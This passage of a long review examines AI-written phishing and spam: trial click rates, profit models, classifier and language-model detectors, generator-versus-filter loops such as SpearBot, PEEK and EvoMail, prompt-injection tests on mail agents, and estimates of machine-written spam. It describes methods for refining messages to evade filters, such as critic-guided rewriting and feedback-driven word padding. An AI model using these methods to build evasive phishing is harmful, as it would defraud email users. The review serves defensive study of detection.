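| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 101 volunteers | 7,741 employees |
| What they expected | Marketing emails | A phishing exercise |
| What the software started with | Name, affiliation and field | Email address |
| Generic email | 12% | About 4% |
| Personalised by a model | 54% | 10% |
| Written by people | 54%, one email for the group | 24%, individual emails |
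| Cost of generating each email | About 4 cents | Under 3 cents |

The recipients' expectations probably explain much of the difference. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up to receive emails suited to their interests, so an invitation about their own research was roughly what they had asked for. The German university had sent its employees training material a week before the trial and told them to delete anything suspicious. Even the generic email did three times as well with the volunteers as with the employees.

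The trials also had different results on whether software can match a person, because the human writers had different tasks. Heiding and colleagues compared machine-written emails tailored to each recipient with a single human-written email sent to everyone. Czybik and colleagues had both a researcher and the software tailor emails using public information about each recipient, and the researcher's emails got more than twice as many clicks. Their models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a brief comparison. A current model would probably narrow the gap, but neither trial shows that machine-written emails are as persuasive as the best human ones.

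Click rates also depend on the organisation, so a rate from one workplace is a poor guide to another. Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, tested machine-written phishing on employees of three organisations. According to Czybik and colleagues, click rates exceeded 30 percent, particularly in smaller companies, although the emails weren't tailored to individuals. That is several times the rate for generic emails at the German university. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a similar trial on a university workforce of about 9,000, found that machine-written emails could match human ones. Pohlmann, Urban and Große-Kampmann (2025), in *Different Seas Different Phishes*, studied simulations at 36 organisations and criticised earlier work for mostly covering one or two.

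Some researchers avoid these problems by rating emails instead of sending them. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares 6,000 real phishing emails from a reporting service with emails that models wrote using social media posts. The machine-written emails scored higher on every quality measured. But a collection of reported emails leaves out convincing phishing that nobody reported, and a high rating doesn't show that a busy employee would click.

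Click rates this high would let a fraudster learn quickly. Suppose 5 percent of people click on one message and 10 percent on another. By the calculation used earlier for Storm's sales, the fraudster needs about 24 clicks on the weaker message to tell the two apart, which means sending each message to about 470 people rather than 300 million. Heiding and colleagues designed their software to record clicks and use them to revise later emails, but their trial compared four fixed methods and did not measure whether repeated revision improved the click rate.

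### What automation is worth to a fraudster

Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. In their model, the profit from each email is

click rate × *q* × $136 − running costs − wage × working time

where *q* is the share of clicks that lead to a payment and $136 is an industry estimate of the average gain from a victim. No one had a good estimate of *q* for phishing, so the researchers used conversion rates from lawful marketing, with 2.35 percent as the middle value. The wage is what the fraudster could earn elsewhere. The figures below use the global average of $2.25 an hour.

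| | Experts' email | Fully automated email |
|---|---|---|
| Expected income per email | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Running costs per email | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Working time per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Profit per hour | $1.20 | $98 |

An automated email earns almost the same as one written by experts, so nearly all of the automated method's advantage comes from the working time. The 30 minutes would be reasonable for an email written to one person, but the experts' email in the trial went to the whole group. If a fraudster spent half an hour writing an email and sent it to 24 people, the same formula would give a profit of about $80 an hour, not far below the automated method's $98. Heiding and colleagues argue that one email would not suit a larger and more varied audience, which is probably true, but their trial didn't test that.

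The article does not show how the researchers arrived at 50. Their hourly figures imply that automation is 36 or 82 times as profitable, depending on *q*, in the two cases where both methods make a profit. The model also leaves out work after the click, such as answering a victim's questions, which was the main cost in Herley's account of scams.

The results are also sensitive to the click rate. Heiding and colleagues calculated that, with a click rate of 54 percent and the middle value of *q*, a fraudster would have to target 9,878 people to break even, counting the $16,120 cost of developing the software. If only 10 percent clicked, as at the German university, the fraudster would have to target about 69,000. Someone who could earn the average American wage would do better in an ordinary job.

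Czybik and colleagues' trial allows a fairer comparison, because their researcher wrote each email separately. At $2.25 an hour, the seven minutes spent on each email cost 26 cents, or about $1.08 per click. At an American wage of $34.55 an hour, a click costs nearly $17. The software's emails cost less than 3 cents each and one in ten got a click, so each click cost about 30 cents. Automation is cheaper per click even though its emails are less persuasive. With a few valuable targets, such as the finance staff of one company, a fraudster would still get more clicks by writing to each person by hand.

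### Text classifiers tested on new mail

In most tests of filters, a language model rewords or imitates stored phishing or spam, and researchers measure how much of the result a classifier still catches. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) found that Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin, a commercial filter from Proofpoint and simpler classifiers were all worse at detecting reworded phishing.

Other results vary widely. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, cite an experiment in which classifiers trained on old collections of mail lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on machine-written messages. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a classifier that had also learned only from older mail, yet scored 91 percent on 333 machine-written spear-phishing emails. That score is F1, which combines the catch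 rate with precision, the share of flagged messages that really are phishing:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

The choice of test mail can explain much of this variation. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) showed how far a score can fall even without a language model. They trained classifiers on phishing from 2005 to 2014 and on legitimate mail sent within the energy company Enron between 1997 and mid-2001. They tested each classifier first on messages from the same periods and then on later ones.

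| Best classifier with spelling correction | Same periods | Later mail |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99.6% | 77.2% |
| Catch rate | 99.4% | 93.1% |
| F1 | 99.5% | 84.4% |
| False positive rate (calculated from the other figures) | 0.09% | 5.5% |

The catch rate fell only a little, but the share of legitimate mail that the classifier flagged rose about 60-fold. All of the legitimate mail came from Enron, and the later messages were at most about a year and a half newer. Enron collapsed in late 2001, so its employees may have been writing about unusual things. Still, a provider relying on the first test would have expected the classifier to block one legitimate message in 1,100, when it would have blocked one in 18.

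Old email collections can also make a classifier look better than it is. In Kulal and colleagues' data, all the legitimate mail was internal correspondence from Enron, and all the phishing was more recent and came from elsewhere. A classifier could do well by recognising Enron's vocabulary without learning much about fraud. According to Toth and colleagues, most widely used collections date from before 2010.

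Kulal and colleagues then automatically altered the spelling of about 500 phishing emails, using full access to the classifiers. The most effective method changed the best classifier's classification of 412 of the 435 emails it attacked. Correcting the spelling and reclassifying the emails restored the right classification for 366 of the 412. But the alterations had been chosen to evade the classifier without spelling correction, and a spammer who could test messages against both together would keep the ones that still got through. Spelling correction also doesn't help when a language model rewords the message in correctly spelled English.

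### Language models as detectors

A language model can also judge a message without training on labelled mail. Heiding and colleagues gave two models 381 emails, each with its sender's address, and asked them to rate how suspicious each one was on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted any email that scored 50 or more as phishing.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
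|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, from the trial | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| Machine-written, to invented people | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Written by experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

Claude caught 97.25 percent of the phishing emails with no false positives, which is better than the published results for most filters trained for the task. GPT-4o did much worse on the same emails, so Claude's result is weak evidence about language models in general. Lowering the threshold wouldn't have helped GPT-4o much, because it gave the phishing emails from the trial an average score of 32 and the legitimate ones an average of 22. Claude's averages were 83 and 15.

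The test was less thorough than the number of emails suggests. The researchers used the same instructions to generate all 301 machine-written emails, so a detector that noticed one recurring feature could catch them all. Claude often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion, but that clue would be missing if a fraudster wrote from a supplier's hijacked account. All ten phishing emails that Claude missed were ordinary ones from sources that included a collection dating from 2007.

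Toth and colleagues ran a larger test. They started with 3,300 real emails, which their sources had labelled as phishing, spam or legitimate, and had a language model write six new versions of each, for a total of 23,100 messages, 19,800 of them machine-written. Gemini 3.1 Pro and an older open-weight model, Qwen 2.5 72B, then sorted the messages into the same three categories, first from the text alone and then with the sender, links and attachment names as well.

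Gemini and Qwen were both good at detecting phishing. Gemini mistook 33 phishing messages for legitimate mail when it had only the text, and 13 when it also had the extra information. Qwen mistook 1,190 with only the text and 882 with the extra information. Rewording the messages made Qwen less accurate but left Gemini's results unchanged or slightly better.

Neither model could reliably recognise other spam. Gemini identified 29 percent of it from the text and 25 percent with the extra information, and called most of the rest legitimate. It may not have misread these messages, because an advertisement is spam if the recipient never asked for it, and the text and links don't show whether they did. If a provider used Gemini's verdicts to train a filter, thousands of spam messages would enter the training data as legitimate mail. Rewording the question would not help, because the provider would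 need to know whether the recipient had subscribed or had opened earlier messages from the same sender.

The labels contained mistakes too. Gemini classified one supposed phishing email as legitimate, and the researchers found that it was a real inquiry from a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. All six machine-written versions of it had inherited the wrong label. Generating more messages from a collection therefore multiplies its labelling errors.

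A detector's performance depends on its instructions as well as its model. Heiding and colleagues found that models did better when asked directly whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was, although the direct question made Mistral flag many legitimate emails. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), models acting on incoming mail let phishing through more than 97 percent of the time under instructions designed to expose their weaknesses. A provider that words its instructions differently can't assume that a published catch rate will hold.

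Cost is another obstacle to checking all mail this way. Heiding and colleagues put the price of screening 1,000 emails at $3.36 to $8.94, depending on the model. A provider that handled a billion messages a day would pay more than $3 million a day at the lower price. It could use cheaper checks for most mail and send only doubtful messages to the language model, but then a message disguised well enough to fool those checks would never reach the model.

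### Zero false positives in a small test

Claude's perfect record on legitimate mail rests on 18 messages from the researchers' own inboxes. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of legitimate mail, the probability that it makes no mistakes on *n* messages is

(1 − *f*)^*n*

If a detector blocks none of the *n* legitimate messages in a test, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. With 18 messages, the limit is 15 percent. A detector that blocks one legitimate message in seven would have about a 6 percent chance of blocking none of the 18.

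The consequences for a provider depend on how much of its mail is phishing. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 percent. At that rate, a million messages would include 10,000 phishing messages, and a detector with Claude's catch rate would stop 9,725 of them. The table shows how many of the other 990,000 messages it might also block if it had made no mistakes on tests of different sizes.

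| Legitimate messages in the test | Highest plausible false positive rate | Legitimate messages blocked | Share of blocked mail that is legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15.3% | 152,000 | 94% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,800 | 50% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 490 | 5% |

Even if a detector made no errors on 300 legitimate messages, half of what it blocked in use could be mail that people wanted. Showing that its error rate was probably no higher than the 0.05 percent Google reported in 2015 would take about 6,000 legitimate messages without an error. Those messages would also have to be typical of the provider's mail. Messages from a few researchers' inboxes, for example, would probably include few hospital appointments or invoices from small builders.

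In Toth and colleagues' test of 23,100 messages, Gemini labelled 398 legitimate messages as phishing when it saw only the text, and 215 when it also saw the sender, links and attachment names. If about a third of the messages were legitimate, those are false positive rates of around 5 and 3 percent. At 3 percent, a provider would wrongly block nearly 30,000 of the 990,000 legitimate messages, about three for every phishing message it stopped.

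False positives can also change whether a detector is worth its price. Heiding and colleagues compared the price of screening with the losses it would prevent, but did not count the cost of blocking legitimate mail. With their lowest value of *q*, 0.6 percent, each phishing email costs its recipient an average of 44 cents. Screening 1,000 messages, 10 of them phishing, would prevent losses of about $4.30. If the detector also blocked 1 percent of the legitimate messages, it would block about ten. If each of those cost its recipient 50 cents, the loss would cancel out the benefit even before the provider paid for the model. With the highest value of *q*, 7.9 percent, the same screening would prevent about $56 in losses and would easily be worthwhile.

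### Senders, links and retraining

A complete filter also checks the sender's reputation and where the links lead, but most of these tests leave out or imitate that information. The public emails that Toth and colleagues used lacked full links and attachment names, so a language model invented them. Its instructions allowed real company domains in legitimate mail and spam, but only invented or lookalike domains in machine-written phishing. Gemini's improvement with the extra information may therefore come partly from recognising this rule, which real criminals don't have to follow. The data also contained no record of what each domain had sent before.

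Trials that send real email include these checks, but often under unusual conditions. At the German university, the spam filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 messages, but the university had put the researchers' server on the filter's list of trusted senders so that the exercise could go ahead. The figure therefore doesn't show how the filter would have treated the same messages from an unknown sender. Heiding and colleagues used ordinary domains with no exemptions. Mail providers blocked several of the generic emails they tried in a pilot, apparently because of the wording, but none of the machine-written ones. This is better evidence that rewording helps messages get past a complete filter, although it comes from only about 50 machine-written emails to people at universities.

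Checks on senders and links can stop most phishing and still leave reworded messages more likely to get through than ordinary ones. Suppose a text classifier lets through 10 percent of ordinary phishing and 70 percent of reworded phishing, and checks on senders and links independently stop 95 percent of what remains. Then 0.5 percent of ordinary phishing and 3.5 percent of reworded phishing reach the inbox. Rewording makes a message seven times as likely to arrive, the same ratio as without the other checks. If the provider blocks the sending server altogether, rewording does not help the fraudster.

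These tests also used fixed classifiers and models, whereas a working filter would retrain after users reported some of the new messages. The results therefore describe how well new messages evade detection before anyone has labelled them. How long they continue to evade it depends partly on what they have in common besides their wording. Czybik and colleagues sent every employee in the personalised group a different email but reused a small set of invented senders, and noted that the senders' names alone could have identified the campaign.

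## Experiments that set a generator against a filter

In most of the tests above, the sender had one attempt to get past a filter that did not change. Other experiments let software revise its messages after seeing which ones got through, and a few also let the filter learn from the revised messages.

### Learning from what gets through

In 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the naive Bayes filter POPFile, sent himself the same spam message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he used each copy that got past his filter to train a second, "evil" filter, which learned which added words helped copies get through.

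Only 0.04 percent of the messages padded with random words alone reached the inbox. Graham had explained why in *So Far, So Good*. A word picked at random is about as likely to appear in spam as in legitimate mail, and most such words have never appeared in either, so they give the filter no evidence either way. With feedback, the evil filter produced a short list of words, any one of which could get the message past Graham-Cumming's filter.

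Knowing which copies had arrived narrowed the search from the whole dictionary to the words added to those copies. Suppose that 4 of 10,000 copies get through, that each contains 50 added words, and that one good word is enough to get a copy past the filter. The spammer then has at most 200 words to test, and can try each in a separate message.

The feedback came from a web bug, a remote image that the recipient's email program fetches from the sender's server when the recipient opens the message. Turning off remote images stops this feedback. Wittel and Wu add that a web bug shows only that something accessed the message, not necessarily the recipient.

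The words on the list worked for Graham-Cumming's mailbox but might not work for anyone else's. But a spammer can guess some of a person's words without sending any test messages. In the mailing-list post *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) looked at uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the web and found that about 40 percent were strong signs of legitimate mail to his filter. Guessing words this way was less effective than using feedback, but software that researches each recipient, like the program in Heiding and colleagues' trial, could collect them very cheaply.

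How well padding works without feedback also depends on the filter. Wittel and Wu added words to a very short spam message and made 1,000 versions for each number of added words. The filter CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes accepted none of the versions with 100 random dictionary words as legitimate, but it accepted 943 of the 1,000 with 100 common English words. After they trained it on the original spam message, it still accepted 735. The test messages had few headers, so the filters had less evidence than usual.

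Wittel and Wu did not retrain SpamBayes on the padded messages, but they noted that the effect of retraining on false positives should be studied. Also in 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd trained and tested a filter on spam padded with common words. The share of blocked messages that were actually spam fell from 84 to 67 percent in one test and from 94 to 84 percent in another. Nelson and colleagues later studied a poisoning attack that had the same effect.

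One Slashdot reader objected that all of Graham-Cumming's copies contained the same advertisement. A filter that kept learning from the blocked copies would soon link the advertisement's wording to spam so strongly that no added word could outweigh it. That was a good objection in 2004, but a language model can now reword the advertisement in every copy.

### Language models as critics

*SpearBot* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) replaced the mailbox with language models. GPT-4 writes a spear-phishing email to an invented person, and several other models check whether it looks like phishing. If any of them flags the email, GPT-4 revises it using that model's reasons. The loop stops when no model flags the email or after a set number of revisions. The finished emails often got past other detectors, including conventional classifiers and language models.

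A spammer could use such a loop to screen drafts privately. But passing the critics is weaker evidence than delivery, because the critics can't predict how a provider will treat the sending server. The critics also never learn from the emails they wrongly pass. *AgentPhishing* (2026) describes a similar loop with feedback from AI agents that handle email.

### A generator trained to seem real

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *PEEK*, went further by training the generator itself and then using its emails to train classifiers. Their system, originally called the Phishing Evolution Network, works as follows:

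1. The researchers collected about 70,000 phishing emails from 1998 to 2021 and kept 13,800 after removing duplicates, close copies and very short messages.
2. They trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to write phishing emails. At the same time, a much smaller network called the discriminator learned to tell these emails from real ones, and the generator learned to fool it.
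3. GPT-3.5 scored each generated email, and the researchers kept those that it judged to be phishing.
4. An algorithm picked out the accepted emails that differed most from the rest, and the researchers grouped these by topic.
5. They added the accepted emails and the new topics to the training data and started again.

They stopped after two rounds, partly to avoid overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of the training data instead of general patterns.

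Unlike a spam filter, the discriminator distinguishes real emails from generated ones, so the generator learns to write realistic phishing rather than phishing that evades a filter. The experiment used the classifiers only after the last round, so it never tested one against a generator that had adapted to it.

Chen and colleagues compared three versions of Llama to find out what effect the discriminator had. The table shows the share of each version's emails that GPT-3.5 classified as phishing.

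| Generator | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama without further training | 21.4% | 12.6% |
| Llama trained on real phishing | 80.6% | 58.1% |
| Llama trained with the discriminator | 84.8% | 88.1% |

On familiar topics, nearly all of the improvement came from ordinary training. On new topics, the discriminator appears to have added 30 percentage points, but the gain was only 7 or 8 points when measured with two other classifiers on the same generators.

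Chen and colleagues then further trained three published phishing classifiers, either on PEEK's emails or on one of two older collections of machine-written phishing. They tested the classifiers on real phishing and legitimate mail.

| Classifier | Accuracy as published | After first older collection | After second older collection | After PEEK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQ | 32% | 63% | 55% | 90% |
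| ALBERT | 54% | 59% | 58% | 88% |
| RoBERTa | 54% | 83% | 58% | 91% |

PEEK's emails were clearly better for training than the other two collections. The classifiers also became harder to fool with altered wording, though the benefit varied. The success rate of attacks on RoBERTa fell from 44 to 20 percent with one method of swapping words for similar ones, but only from 31 to 28 percent with another.

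The improvement over the published classifiers is less impressive than it looks because those classifiers did about as well as guessing, or worse, before the extra training. Almost any relevant examples could have helped. The phishing emails used for testing also came from the same collections that the generator had learned from. Chen and colleagues did not compare PEEK's emails with the obvious alternative, training the classifiers directly on the 13,800 real ones. Their results therefore don't show that the generated emails have any benefit beyond that of real ones.

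Another of their tests suggests that the generated emails kept a recognisable style. Three further classifiers, trained to distinguish PEEK's phishing from real phishing, each reached 99 percent accuracy. The discriminator was meant to remove such differences. If they are that easy to spot, a filter trained on the generated emails could learn to recognise the generator's style rather than phishing.

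### A filter that stores its failures

*EvoMail* (2025) describes a filter that does learn between rounds. The filter uses each message's text, arrival time, length, attachments and number of links, along with the sender's reputation and the age of the domain. It also uses other messages from the same sender or domain, and a language model helps determine which of these connections matter.

Each round starts with a "red team" program that alters known spam. It can reword the text, change the numbers that represent the message inside the filter, or do both. It scores its attempts by

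*a* × novelty + *b* × evasion − *c* × size of the change

where *a*, *b* and *c* are weights. Novelty is the distance from the most similar failure already in the system's memory. Evasion is how far the filter's spam score falls below 0.5, so a message that scores 0.1 earns 0.4 and one that scores 0.6 earns nothing.

A "blue team" program then collects the altered spam that scored below 0.5 and records what evidence the filter relied on. It groups similar failures and stores one typical example from each group. When the memory is full, it discards the oldest examples. The filter trains on the original labelled mail, the stored failures and the new attacks, and the next round begins. The loop runs for a fixed number of rounds rather than until the attacks stop working.

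Changing the numbers inside the filter is a questionable way to imitate a spammer. No one could write an email that slightly increases the weight of every word. Unless the program rules it out, changing the numbers could also improve the sender's reputation or make the domain older, which a spammer can't do by rewriting an email.

The researchers tested EvoMail on four public email collections and on 60,000 synthetic messages. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and the catch rate.

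| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 83.4 |
| BERT, a language model that classifies text | 86.9 |
| Best other filter combining several kinds of evidence | 88.5 |
| EvoMail | 89.6 |
| EvoMail without the language model | 75.4 |
| EvoMail with a fixed choice of related messages | 86.3 |
| EvoMail without memory | 84.8 |

EvoMail beat the best alternative by about one point. Its average precision was 89.9 percent, so about one in ten messages it flagged was legitimate, which is far too many for an email provider.

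The language model and the memory both seem to matter, but the researchers never tested EvoMail without the red team, so the experiment can't show whether the generated attacks helped. EvoMail's F1 score rose from 78 to nearly 89 percent over ten rounds. However, each round also trained the filter further on the ordinary labelled mail, so it would probably have improved without any new attacks.

### When the labels are known in advance

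Unlike a filter that trains on its own labels, the researchers running these loops know that a generated message is spam, because they started with spam or asked for it. In the earlier self-training example, the filter mislabelled 900 of the 1,000 spam messages that contained a new word. If the provider's own generator had written those messages, all 1,000 would have entered the training data as spam. Machine-learning researchers call this supervised adversarial training. It provides correct labels for the messages that fool the filter, but it helps against real spammers only if the generator finds the same tricks they do.

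In practice the labels are not always so certain. A generator asked for phishing can produce a harmless message, and PEEK relied on GPT-3.5 to remove these. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 1,000 emails, about 5 percent of those it called phishing were legitimate. The opposite mistake may matter more, because the researchers discarded any phishing email subtle enough for GPT-3.5 to label harmless, and such emails might have been the most useful for training a classifier. SpearBot instead keeps revising an email until its critics no longer recognise it as phishing.

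EvoMail's published formulas reintroduce some of the danger of self-training. For each failure, the memory stores the spam score the filter gave at the time, and the formulas penalize a later version of the filter for departing from that score. If the filter wrongly gave a phishing email 0.2, this penalty is smallest when the next version also gives it 0.2. Another part of the formula uses the true label, but only for attacks from the current round. If the software followed the formulas exactly, the memory would preserve old mistakes. But removing the memory made EvoMail worse, so the software probably uses the correct labels and the published formula contains an error.

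### Does the opponent have to adapt?

More training data usually helps a classifier, so an experiment has to separate the benefit of an adapting opponent from that of having more examples. *RADAR* (2026), on detecting machine-written fake news, describes a good way to do this by comparing three detectors. The first trains on 500 fake articles in each of five rounds, written by a generator that revises its approach each time. The second trains once on 2,500 articles from a generator that never changes. The third receives 500 articles per round from the unchanging generator.

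The second and third detectors see the same amount of fake news, so comparing them shows whether training in rounds matters. Comparing the third with the first shows whether the generator's adaptation matters. The researchers also test the detector on articles from an attacker that played no part in its training. Neither PEEK nor EvoMail included controls like these for its classifiers.

*CoDeL* (2026) tested adaptation by holding each side fixed in turn. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in the first and last rounds.

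| What adapts | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender | 29% | 3% |
| Defender only | 40% | 0% |
| Attacker only | 27% | 66% |

The defender cut successful attacks by an unchanging attacker to 4.5 percent within three rounds and then had little left to learn. A score of zero therefore mostly shows that the defender had learned one set of attacks. The fall to 3 percent when both sides adapted is better evidence, because the attacker kept looking for new weaknesses. But the attacker may have run out of new attacks, and only a test with a different attacker could rule that out.

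Graham-Cumming's experiment resembles the bottom row, with an attacker that learned and a filter that did not adapt to the attack.

### Recognising spam or recognising the generator

The most direct evidence on whether training on generated mail helps a filter catch real spam comes from an experiment without rounds. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* reports tests on 13,692 real emails and a second set of the same size that included machine-written phishing. The researchers trained several classifiers on one set and tested them on mail of the same kind or the other kind. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

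| Classifier | Trained and tested on real mail | Trained on generated, tested on real | Trained on real, tested on generated | Trained and tested on generated mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent network | 94.5 | 79.8 | 91.8 | 94.2 |
| T5-base | 98.9 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 97.8 |
| ModernBERT | 99.2 | 94.0 | 87.3 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 1.5B | 99.3 | 94.2 | 92.8 | 97.5 |
| Phi-4 mini | 99.1 | 90.2 | 91.2 | 98.0 |

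For the four larger models, training on generated mail instead of real mail lowered accuracy on real mail by 5 to 9 points, which meant 6 to 11 times as many mistakes. The smallest classifiers, four recurrent networks, did much worse. After training on generated mail, they caught 88 to 95 percent of generated phishing but only 45 to 63 percent of real phishing, because much of what they had learned applied only to machine-written messages.

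Classifiers trained on real mail were also less accurate on generated messages than those trained on generated mail, so a provider that expects machine-written phishing has a reason to include examples of it in its training data. When trained and tested on a mixture, three of the four larger models scored slightly higher than the average of their separate results on real and generated mail, while Phi-4 mini scored about two points lower.

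The mixed test combines the results for generated and real mail, so it doesn't answer the main question. A classifier could have improved on generated messages and become slightly worse on real ones. Training on the mixture and testing on real mail alone would have shown whether this happened. The researchers also split the messages at random. Many of the generated emails were rewordings of real ones, so the training data may have included originals whose reworded versions were in the test, which would make the mixture look more useful than it is.

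These generated messages came from commercial language models that did not adapt to the classifiers. A filter might learn more from an adapting generator because the messages vary more, or less because they exploit weaknesses that no spammer would use. Neither PEEK nor EvoMail compares an adapting generator with a fixed one on real spam, so they don't settle this.

### Forgetting, cycling and later mail

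A filter that learns a generator's latest trick may forget an earlier one. Suppose the generator has three tricks, and the filter can recognise only two at a time. The generator always uses the one that the filter does not recognise.

| Round | Trick that gets through | Tricks the filter knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | B | A and B |
| 3 | C | B and C |
| 4 | A | C and A |
| 5 | B | A and B |

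The cycle can continue forever, with new spam getting through in every round. If the researchers test the filter only on the messages it has just learned from, it will appear to succeed every time. They would notice the problem if they tested it on tricks from all earlier rounds. EvoMail discards its oldest examples when its memory is full, so it could fall into this cycle if the red team had enough tricks.

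Dalvi and colleagues found cycling in their simulated game in 2004, but the PEEK and EvoMail researchers reported no test for it. PEEK could hardly have shown cycling, because it had only two rounds and no classifier took part until both were over. Neither group reported the false positive rate after each round or checked whether the classifiers still caught older spam. SpearBot's critics never change, so they can't get worse at catching older messages.

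EvoMail came closest with a test of changing spam. The test used three phases of synthetic mail: simple templates, then disguised characters and changing domains, then machine-written phishing. The filter trained on the first phase and then updated itself on the next two without returning to earlier mail. Testing it on the first phase again would have measured forgetting, but the published results give only one score for each phase.

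The score is the share of pairs, each with one spam and one legitimate message, that the filter ranks correctly. EvoMail's score fell from 0.964 in the first phase to 0.917 in the third, and BERT's fell from 0.951 to 0.881. The researchers concluded that EvoMail coped better because its score dropped less. EvoMail was the better filter throughout, but its error rate grew by almost the same factor as BERT's. EvoMail went from ranking 3.6 percent of pairs wrongly to 8.3 percent, about 2.3 times as many, and BERT went from 4.9 to 11.9 percent, about 2.4 times as many.

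About a tenth of the attacks in the third phase were of kinds that EvoMail had not seen in training. Its F1 score on these was 82.9, compared with 79.4 for the best alternative. This suggests that it had learned more than particular tricks, but the same researchers had designed all three phases, and real spammers might change their messages in ways the researchers did not think of.

None of these email experiments tested whether training on generated messages improves detection of real spam from a later period. A provider could test this by training one copy of its filter on last month's labelled mail and another on the same mail plus generated spam. It would then set their thresholds so that both blocked the same share of legitimate mail, and compare how much of this month's spam each one missed. The TREC messages that EvoMail used arrived over months, so researchers could run a small version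 of this test on public data. Because those messages date from 2007 and 2008, this smaller test would show only whether generated messages help a filter catch spam that people wrote.

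## What measurements of real mail show

Whether a provider gains anything by training on generated spam depends partly on how much real spam is written by language models and how much of that spam already gets past filters. The best figures for the two come from different collections of mail.

### How much spam language models write

No one can tell for certain whether a person or a model wrote a particular email. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda therefore treated mail sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human-written, because almost no spammer used a language model before then. Their dataset contained hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

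They ran three programs designed to recognise machine-written text. To measure each program's false alarm rate, they ran it on emails from before ChatGPT and treated any it flagged as false alarms. They also had language models write a varied set of emails to measure how much machine-written text each program could recognise.

With these two rates, anyone can estimate the share of machine-written mail. If a detector flags a share *f* of human-written mail and a share *t* of machine-written mail, then

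share machine-written = (share flagged − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Suppose a detector flags 2 percent of the old mail, 80 percent of the researchers' own machine-written emails, and 41 percent of the mail from a recent month. The estimated machine-written share for that month is (0.41 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or 50 percent. But spammers may use other models or edit the results, so *t*, the share of machine-written mail that the detector flags, is uncertain. Setting *t* to 1, which assumes the detector catches all machine-written mail, gives the lowest possible estimate, about 40 percent.

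Using their most precise detector, the researchers estimated that language models generated at least 51 percent of the spam and 14 percent of the business email compromise in their April 2025 data. All three detectors showed a steady rise in AI-generated mail after ChatGPT's release. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* and Wang's (2025) *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* both omit "at least".

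The method assumes that the false alarm rate stays the same, but human-written spam also changes over time. In the invented example, if the rate had risen from 2 to 10 percent by the recent month, the correct estimate would be 44 percent instead of 50. That error would not change the overall conclusion. The difference between spam and business email compromise is less certain. A request for a bank transfer may be only two sentences long, which gives a detector little text to analyze, so missed machine-written fraud may explain some of the difference.

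A more serious limitation is that the collection contains only mail that Barracuda caught. Suppose spammers send equal amounts of human-written and machine-written spam, and a filter stops 99.9 percent of the human-written messages and 99 percent of the machine-written ones. Machine-written messages then make up about half of what the filter catches but 91 percent of what it misses. We can therefore learn very little from the 51 percent figure about the spam that reaches people. The figure is also a share of emails rather than of spammers, so a few large senders who started using a model could account for much of the rise.

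The estimate is more than a year and a half old. The share is probably higher today, because it was still rising in April 2025 and models have improved. More recent reports on real mail mostly measure other things. For example, Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of September 2026, but a rise in volume doesn't show whether people or AI wrote the messages.

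### Polished messages and reworded copies

According to Barracuda, the machine-written emails were more formal than the human-written ones, with fewer grammatical mistakes and more sophisticated language, but conveyed about the same sense of urgency. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, concluded that attackers were mainly using AI to improve their emails rather than to change their strategy.

The finding about style is partly circular, because the researchers identified machine-written emails with detectors that themselves respond to style. If a detector tends to flag formal, correct English, the emails it flags will be more formal and correct whoever wrote them. This objection applies less to the finding about urgency, which supports Hao's view that the frauds themselves had not changed much.

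The researchers also found groups of spam emails that seemed to be rewordings of one message. Barracuda says attackers "appear to be" testing which wording gets past filters and attracts more clicks. Wang lists this testing among the study's findings without that qualification.

A simpler reason to reword a message is to keep a filter from recognising it as one it has already seen. This requires no feedback, and Storm's templates already varied every message in 2008. To show that spammers were testing versions against each other, researchers would need evidence that results affected what was sent next, such as a separate tracking code for each version, followed by a batch that used only the most successful one. Barracuda can see the messages sent to its customers, but not the spammer's record of clicks and payments. The reworded copies therefore show that spammers can now vary their messages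 easily, but not that they learn from the results.

### How much spam commercial filters stop

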